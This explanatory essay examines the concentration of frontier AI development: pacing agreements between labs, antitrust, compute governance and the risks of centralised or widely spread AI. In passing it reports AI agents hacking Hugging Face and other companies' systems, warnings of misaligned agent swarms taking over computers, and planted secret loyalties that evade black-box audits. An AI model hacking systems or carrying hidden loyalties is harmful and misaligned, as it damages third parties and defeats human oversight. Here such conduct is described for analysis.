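Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposed three steps. Developers would first admit permanent outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

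The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI expressed support on the day the essay appeared, which shows that four companies can start a conversation quickly. Within three weeks, six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia had also signed a White House accord on safety. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee.

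However, the accord is voluntary and does not limit the speed of development. Its main subjects are internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Developers would find most of these useful even if their rivals ignored them, which probably made the accord easy to sign.

Anthropic's delay went further because it postponed some work. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks.

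Both could be right. Anthropic may lose much of its lead in six weeks while the field hardly slows, because its competitors keep working and Anthropic can continue smaller experiments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all this progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would achieve in a year what would have taken about 21 months at the earlier pace.

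Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The delay was probably real, because Anthropic told investors about it and false statements to investors carry legal penalties. But Anthropic told them in October that it was delaying the training by more than a month, so the delay was not a response to anything OpenAI proposed in November.

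Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem. According to thezvi, neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Without full access, it is harder to detect a breach quickly, and an agreement needs quick detection to last.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more direct agreement on 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay. Developers would set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and have to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding each limit. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

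A common measure would make breaches easier to detect only if it captured what makes a model dangerous. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied within days that the proposed measure misses much of a model's capability and is easy to manipulate. Developers could keep to the limit and still improve their models through reinforcement learning. The companies disagreed about what to measure before agreeing on any limit, even though only a few were involved.

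### Would China undermine an American agreement?

An agreement between American developers would leave out their Chinese competitors, which Amodei puts 6 to 12 months behind. If the Americans slowed to half speed while the Chinese continued at full speed, the Americans would lose half a month of their lead every month and use it up in 12 to 24 months. They would gain 6 to 12 extra months for safety work. They could gain more if Chinese developers also slowed down, which is likely to some extent because those developers learn so much from American models.

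Export controls could extend this period by widening the lead, and Amodei wants the United States to keep them while it seeks coordination with China. But the controls also give China a reason to distrust the plan, which Chinese state media described as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Tom's Hardware quotes *China Daily*'s objection that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global."

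The American government was not enthusiastic either. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His government later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline may prevent misunderstandings, but it does not require either country to slow AI development.

Merging American developers would not remove this rivalry, and might intensify it if the Chinese government saw the merged company as a national project. The effect described in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is especially troubling between two states, since each can tell itself that the other will take the risk anyway.

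### When does a safety agreement become a cartel?

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to offer customers less. Six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that a joint slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They treat the four chief executives' public statements as part of an illegal agreement. Public support for an idea is much weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract with dates and limits would be.

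The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If a law limited the speed of development, each developer would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its competitors.

American officials mostly think that developers can cooperate on safety without special permission. Antitrust agencies accepted in 2014 that companies could share technical information about cyber threats, and AI developers could probably also share warnings about dangerous model behaviour. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that release dates, training budgets and the speed of development are much more sensitive under antitrust law. A company may slow its own work for safety, but a joint slowdown looks more like an agreement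 to restrict output.

The companies disagreed about whether they needed an antitrust exemption. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had already worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk. In mid-September, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said no company had asked to meet him, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

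FTC chair Andrew Ferguson distrusts companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thinks the combination would protect established firms from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, also objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind an antitrust waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that expensive rules would hurt new companies most.

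Their suspicion has a basis in the theory, because the condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/n applies to price-fixing as well as to safety. Three developers that can hold one another to a slower pace may also be able to hold one another to higher prices. A slowdown could raise their profits even without a secret agreement on prices, because each model would stay competitive for longer and the developers could delay paying for the next one. Regulators therefore can't judge a slowdown by its stated purpose, though this doesn't prove that Amodei's concern about safety is insincere.

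Clearer guidance would help with some of this. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. ICLE proposed a market-share threshold of 25% for research partnerships. If legal protection depended on the partners' combined share staying below that threshold, no two of the three market leaders could qualify together on Menlo's figures, even though their cooperation matters most.

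A requirement that applies to every frontier developer avoids much of the problem. Amodei now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, independent tests and permanent evaluators, and would limit how quickly developers use AI to improve AI. The legislation could also block training or release when capabilities advance faster than safety. An exemption like the one in California's law would spare small developers.

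### Does concentration make AI easier to regulate?

Sastry and colleagues see compute as a useful point of control partly because so few companies make the chips, and a supplier can refuse to deliver them. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power. Regulators can count chips and measure what they do.

A government could therefore require chipmakers and cloud companies to report large sales or training runs. It could also give more compute to research that benefits the public, or stop a developer that ignored safety rules from getting more. Reports would make secret training runs easier to detect, and the threat of losing access to chips would make cheating on voluntary agreements less profitable.

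The case for governing AI through compute depends on concentration among chipmakers and cloud companies. It gives little reason to want OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to dominate the market for models, because even if fifty companies trained frontier models, they would still need chips from the same few suppliers. Inspecting three developers would take fewer experts than inspecting fifty, but a regulator could focus on the largest training runs in either case.

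Sastry and colleagues also warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy, harm the economy and centralise power. They recommend exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, protecting commercial secrets and reviewing the rules regularly. Reviews are essential because the compute needed for a given capability falls roughly threefold each year. If a model takes 10^26 operations today, a model with the same capability would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, so a rule with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss it. Smuggled chips and distillation create further gaps in the controls.

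Large developers are also harder to stop. A regulator that found a serious fault in one of three leading models would have to weigh the danger against the disruption of switching the model off. Nearly half the executives in the Zapier survey expected that disruption to be severe. The block on Fable 5 shows that the American government can act against a leading developer, but doing so will cause more disruption as more businesses depend on the same few models.

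Microsoft's Satya Nadella disagrees with those who expect dominance to bring stability, arguing that a frontier without an ecosystem is not stable. In the software industry, an ecosystem usually means the many companies that build products on a shared technology and make money from it. One reason to agree with him is that businesses with several suppliers can survive the failure of one. Another is that governments and companies that gain little from AI have little reason to protect the firms that control it.

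But thousands of businesses could build products on the same three models. This would spread the income from AI without making the models more varied, and a fault in one model could affect all the products built on it. Nadella's claim is therefore a better argument for sharing the benefits of AI than for having many frontier developers. Microsoft has an interest in the question, because it sells cloud services and applications that use other companies' models. Nadella attended the White House meeting on the safety accord but did not sign the accord.

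### Do large developers take more care?

Large developers can afford safety work that a small company could not. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. That is nearly twice what Anthropic raised from investors in 2022. But such a large contract also makes the evaluator financially dependent on the company it evaluates, so it might be better for a regulator to choose the evaluator and charge the developer.

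Size and money have not prevented serious incidents. OpenAI was one of the world's best-funded developers when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, and believes that every frontier developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own. Hindustan Times cites a Reuters report that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems.

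These incidents show that one large developer can make a mistake on a scale that many small ones could not. They don't show that small developers are safer. Few small developers could have run 1,200 agents on an unreleased frontier model, so they had less opportunity to cause such an accident, and their accidents may also have attracted less attention. A fair comparison would need incident counts at similar levels of use and capability, which nobody has published.

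A large company has more to lose if it must pay for damage its AI causes. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by taking over computers across the internet. A company as rich as Google could pay for a good part of that damage, while a small start-up would go bankrupt. But shareholders can't lose more than their investment, so even the largest company would bear only a small part of the cost of the worst disasters.

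Large developers also have more to lose by stopping. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and cost it revenue. If funding fell, its fixed compute bills would increase the pressure to release new products. A developer can more easily afford to delay training a future model than to withdraw one that customers already pay for. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November as it prepared to delay their successor.

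Anthropic gave up more when it held back the first Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei says this probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months. Investors did not seem worried by the later six-week training delay. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day the delay was announced, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so it is unclear how much of the rise had to do with safety. Such a short delay is also weak evidence of how investors would respond if caution led Anthropic to lose its place among the leading developers.

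## What are the dangers of centralised AI development?

Centralised AI development could let one or a few organisations raise prices, influence politics, shape what people read or, in the extreme, help someone seize a state. These dangers require very different amounts of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe would follow. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence would become harmful and why the usual means of correction would fail.

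### Prices, dependence and private rules

Competition pushed the price of AI models down in 2026, so the concern about high prices mainly applies to products that are harder to replace. Von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, expects these to include personal agents, which buy things, send emails and make reservations for their users. An agent with information about its user's habits and access to their bank, calendar and messages is harder to give up than a chatbot. Google already bundles its agent with Search and Android, and Meta bundles its own with WhatsApp and Instagram. A company with enough users could charge shops an unreasonable commission on every purchase.

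At least six companies offered personal agents in November 2026, and von Thun accepts that worrying about monopoly may seem premature. His case holds only if bundling ends this competition. That could happen, but Google's search engine and phone software did not stop OpenAI from taking the lead in chatbots.

The profits could still go to very few people. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that a few AI companies could capture a disproportionate share of the gains, according to The Tribune's *AIs biggest risk lies in concentration of capital and power*.

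Dependence also gives a supplier power over more than price. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, examines what this means for human rights in the European Union. A company's terms of service can determine which research its users may do, how long it keeps their data and when it may suspend an account. Marciniak calls this private governance, because the decisions are private in law but can affect people much as public rules do.

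In his account, the risk to rights is greatest when people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. A dominant supplier of recruitment software could meet all four conditions. Rejected applicants might never learn why they were rejected, and the employer might be unable to find out either.

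Marciniak does not treat concentration as a violation in itself. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so most private decisions fall under other laws, such as those on data protection and employment. He reviews existing studies and does not measure how much harm concentration causes. Some of the problems he cites could also arise in a competitive market. In parts of London, data centres compete with new housing for scarce grid capacity, and fifty small companies would need about as much electricity as a few large ones to do the same computing. He replies that a few very large customers can influence how a grid expands and can still build elsewhere.

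### Political influence

Companies can turn money into political influence by lobbying, by funding election campaigns and by making governments dependent on their investment. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman compares AI with the American railways of the late nineteenth century, when alliances of businessmen bribed politicians to protect their monopolies. Railway construction took 2.24% of US output a year between 1870 and 1890. He cites an estimate that data centres will take 3.63% a year from 2025 to 2032, or $10.3 trillion in total. A government might well hesitate to restrict an industry that supports so much of its economy.

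*The Closing Window* (2026) cites a count by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that one in four federal lobbyists now works on AI. The count probably includes lobbyists for publishers, hospitals and trade unions, some of whom want stricter rules.

Lobbying doesn't always succeed. In 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's best model, President Trump rejected the slowdown that Dario Amodei had proposed, and the chair of the FTC distrusted the industry's request for an antitrust exemption. The leading developers also disagree with one another, which limits what they can win as a group, whereas a single dominant company would not have that problem. Reform may also come late, as it did in the railway era, when it took decades to follow the corruption.

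### Control over what models say and refuse

A developer decides which requests its model refuses and how the model treats disputed subjects. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so a small bias in its answers could reach far more people than any newspaper does.

In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the model's instructions. One edit was enough to change what a great many people read. Users noticed it quickly, but a slight and consistent bias would be much harder to spot.

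*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measured one such bias by asking 24 models, half American and half Chinese, for help with gaining power or taking it from others. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from others and 23.6% of requests to take it from someone else. For requests to take power, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the target was one person to 41.3% when it was a whole society.

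Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% for the most compliant model to 35% for the strictest, so a person's chances of getting help depended heavily on whose model they asked. If one company had the whole market, its refusal policy would apply to every user.

The results do not show that company leaders already steer their models for political ends. American and Chinese models had similar biases, and both were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others. This pattern probably comes from training data or methods that developers share. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning and used very simple instructions, so commercial products may behave differently.

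### Loss of outside scrutiny

Outsiders can check a company's claims about its models only if they have the means to test those models. Universities have far less compute than frontier developers, so they can't rebuild a frontier model to see how it came to behave as it does. Marciniak adds that free cloud credits may steer researchers towards topics that suit the provider's platform. Scientists who are formally free to study AI can therefore still depend on the company they are studying.

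However, much useful scrutiny needs little compute. The *PowerBench* team, most of them based at Argentine universities, collected 495,936 answers without training a frontier model, but they could see only what the models wrote. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that tests of this kind mostly missed loyalties that researchers had planted in models, whereas checks of the training data reliably found the planted examples. Outside researchers therefore need access to a developer's data and training records at least as much as they need chips.

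### Many users sharing one failure

If many businesses rely on the same AI supplier, one failure can stop them all at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns of such correlated failures because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have most of the corporate market. Suppose that 1,000 businesses each lose their AI supplier for one day a year. If they are spread evenly across 50 suppliers that fail on different days, 20 businesses stop at a time, but if they all use one supplier, all 1,000 stop together. Each business loses one day either way, but an economy can cope with 20 simultaneous stoppages much more easily than with 1,000.

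The best example so far is the US government order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

The order did not cover Anthropic's older models or its competitors' models, so most customers had another model they could use. Half of the businesses on Ramp that pay for AI already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. But a second supplier offers less protection if it rents from the same cloud company as the first, or if the same government can give both the same order.

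### Could a small group seize power with AI?

The most serious danger is that AI could help a few people take control of a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the most detailed case for this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Their argument has five premises:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and engineers.
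2. Those people can refuse, which helps to protect democracies.
3. Advanced AI systems could do much of their work.
4. A small group could gain control of such systems.
5. The group could act before courts, rival companies or other parts of the state stopped it.

History supports the first two premises. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Company staff have similar power on a smaller scale. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees petitioned against the company's work on autonomous warfare, and its managers gave up a military contract, as Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan recall in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022). The possibility of refusal is not a reliable safeguard, since many coups have succeeded with human soldiers, but it means a plotter must persuade many people, any of whom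 might reveal the plot.

The evidence for the third premise is strongest for work on computers. In 2025 a group backed by the Chinese state used Claude for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The operators still had to check the results, because Claude invented some of them. There is much less evidence that AI could replace the soldiers and police who would have to hold a capital city.

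For the fourth premise, Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a few people could gain control. A head of government could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. A company's leaders, or someone who hacked its systems, could give a model a secret loyalty. That loyalty might spread when the army bought the model or when the model helped train its successors. Finally, leaders could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack or develop weapons that nobody else had.

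*PowerBench* offers only limited reassurance here. The models it tested refused 41.3% of requests to take power from a society and gave at least some help with the rest. The requests were short and named no method, so this is far from showing that a model would help carry out a coup. But refusals mainly restrain customers, because a developer's own leaders could train a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Martorell and colleagues describe existing work on people who use AI to seek power as largely theoretical.

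The fifth premise is the weakest when the plotter is a company. In 2026 the leading developers were usually only months apart, and each operated under a government that had an army and courts and controlled the developer's electricity supply. A chief executive would have to turn a short technical lead into physical control before rivals or the government reacted. The lead could grow quickly if AI took over AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that people with secret access to frontier systems could then use them to persuade important decision-makers, and that automating the work of the state would reduce the number of people whose consent a plotter needs. It also suggests that the spread of AI capabilities to others could help preserve checks on power.

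A head of government starts from a much stronger position, because soldiers and officials already take his orders. He doesn't need a concentrated AI market either, since several competing companies could sell him obedient systems. Competition protects better against secret loyalties and exclusive access, because rival developers have the skill and the commercial incentive to expose a secret loyalty.

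Korinek and Vipra warn about the power of a concentrated AI industry on economic grounds. If AI could do any cognitive work, the market for AI models would in effect be the entire economy, so they see competition policy as a check on political power too. They don't explain how a company would overcome a government that tried to tax it, regulate it or break it up. Davidson and colleagues offer a mechanism, but each of its steps adds uncertainty.

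### One national or international project

The most extreme form of centralisation would be a single project, probably run by or with a government, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work people can do. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares such a project with several competing ones. It concludes that a single project would probably be worse because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

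A single project would end the race between Western companies. Forethought thinks the benefit might be modest, because regulation could also slow competing companies, and competition can encourage them to publish safety research and scrutinise one another's models. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining all Western compute could extend the American lead and allow a pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by combining its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or even blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

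Centralisation could make AI development more or less secure. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could probably get the best government protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it could have as many staff and buildings to protect as several smaller projects. The government could instead protect several companies or require them to meet strict security standards.

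It is clearer that centralisation would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best models to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the government, which would weaken one of the main outside checks on it. Its designers could add independent oversight or let many companies sell access to its models, but its leaders could abandon these rules once they were powerful enough, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive.

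Supporters of one project reply that every additional developer is another chance for something to go terribly wrong. They compare each project to a draw from an urn that contains some disastrous AI systems, an idea that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If each project has an independent probability p of causing a disaster, the probability that at least one of n projects does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

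If each project carries an independent 5% risk, the total risk is 5% for one project and about 23% for five. But five projects that used similar methods would tend to make the same mistakes, so their failures would be correlated and the total risk would be lower. A single project that trained five dangerous models in succession would also take the risk five times. The number of risky models may therefore matter more than the number of organisations.

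Some supporters add that one project would slow progress considerably and allow more time for safety research. Opponents answer that one responsible company among several could help everyone by publishing a reliable safety method or convincing evidence that the standard way of training AI is dangerous.

People disagree partly because they rank the risks differently. The researchers at Forethought put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which they say is lower than many other estimates. Someone who thought it was 50% might reasonably accept more risk of dictatorship to reduce it. The researchers also acknowledge that regulating several companies well might be impossible, and that perhaps only a single project could protect its models from theft.

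High training costs favour a small number of projects, but not necessarily one. Some people think a single project is inevitable because these costs keep rising, but Forethought replies that two projects can survive if revenue is more than double the cost of training. That threshold is too low if they compete on price. Under the √(S/F) formula, two developers need total sales (S) of at least four times the fixed cost (F).

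An international project might make it harder for any one government to abuse its control. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. He includes a draft treaty but says its details are almost certainly wrong. A treaty could divide the votes among many countries, but the police of the country hosting the data centres could still enter them, even if the treaty forbade it.

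### The dangers of spreading AI widely

Wide distribution would put powerful models in the hands of more people who want to misuse them. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined the cyber skills of Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model. In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

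Closed models can be dangerous too, as the spying campaign that used Claude showed. But Anthropic detected that campaign, and a developer that runs its own models can close a suspicious account. Nobody can cut off an attacker who has downloaded a model, or recall the copies. Korinek and Vipra therefore accept that open release would no longer be feasible if models posed severe safety risks, and that competition might have to give way to safety. In their view, a policy that limits a company's power could also increase the danger from everyone else.

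The danger depends partly on how good the victims' security is. The AI-run attacks known so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Better basic security would protect against such attacks whether they used open or closed models, but it would do little against someone who used a model to help make a biological weapon.

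Wide distribution also makes agreements harder. In the simple model of a safety agreement, twenty developers have to be far more patient than two for the agreement to hold, and millions of people with their own copies could hardly reach one. Clifton and colleagues, whose company Algovera promoted blockchain technology, wanted to replace company control with online organisations in which every member votes, but they listed serious problems with the proposal. One person with many anonymous accounts could capture the vote, and any voter told about a dangerous discovery could leak it. Large groups also often fail to solve shared problems even when they know the solution, as with climate change.

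A vote open to everyone does not guarantee a representative result. In informal surveys, 79% of the members of organisations that hold such votes were men between 20 and 40.

### How large are public compute programmes?

Governments can build compute for universities, regulators and small companies without taking over AI development. The largest public machines are still small by a frontier developer's standards. The following table compares them with the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025:

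| Public machine or plan | Chips | Approximate H100e | Share of OpenAI's 2025 fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5,448 | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| One planned EU "AI gigafactory" | about 100,000 | 250,000 | 14% |

Isambard-AI and JUPITER opened in 2025 and use Nvidia chips that are each about as fast as an H100. The gigafactory figure assumes newer chips 2.5 times as fast. In 2025 the European Union planned up to five of these sites, which would together have about 1.25 million H100e. That is less than OpenAI already had, and OpenAI's fleet will be much larger by the time the sites open.

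Public machines of this size cannot keep up with the leaders in training, but researchers can use them to scrutinise models. Isambard-AI has enough chips to run about 85 copies of Kimi K3, at 64 chips each. Marciniak wants public machines to favour independent evaluation and projects that dominant companies have no commercial reason to support. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to pool resources within their region and secure the ability to run models, because almost none of them can train models at the leaders' pace.

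### Who can restrain a company's leaders?

Checks inside companies cost much less than new data centres. Davidson and colleagues want developers to forbid their models from helping with coups, whoever gives the order, and to let independent experts check the models for secret loyalties. They also recommend that developers maintain strong security against their own staff and be more open about how they use their compute. For example, a company could require two people from different departments to approve any change to a model's training data and keep a record that outsiders can inspect.

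A company's board can struggle to restrain its chief executive. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, but they could face the same problem if employees and investors sided with the chief executive.

The episode also shows how much power employees have while a company needs them. If AI systems did most of the research, a leader or a board could ignore employees' threats to resign. Formal checks would then have to replace some of the protection that staff now provide.

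Outside checks on AI companies have to come from several sources, because a government that supervises a company may also want to use the company's models to gain power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a system of separated powers in which people, the state and companies restrain one another and AI systems count as a fourth actor. Spreading oversight makes it harder for one institution to take control. But treating AI systems as actors could make it easier for the companies that build them to avoid responsibility.

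### Sharing access without sharing weights

A leading developer could also let others use its models without letting them download the weights. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, which would stop it from hoarding new capabilities or charging monopoly prices. A single project could do only the pre-training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt and sell its models. The project could still watch for misuse and block dangerous customers.

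Whoever can block a dangerous customer can also block anyone else. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 affected people who had paid for access and done nothing wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. But a foreign government's guarantee offers little protection if that government can cancel it during a crisis, when the other country would need it most.

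Forethought also proposes a limited form of weight-sharing, in which the leader would have to sell rival projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra chips. If it grows twelvefold a year, those models would be about 11 months old. In 2026, anyone could already download models that were only four to eight months behind, so the rule would change little at first. It would start to matter if the leader pulled far ahead or if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights. Buyers would then need security as good as the leader's, because a thief could steal the weights from whichever buyer had the weakest security.
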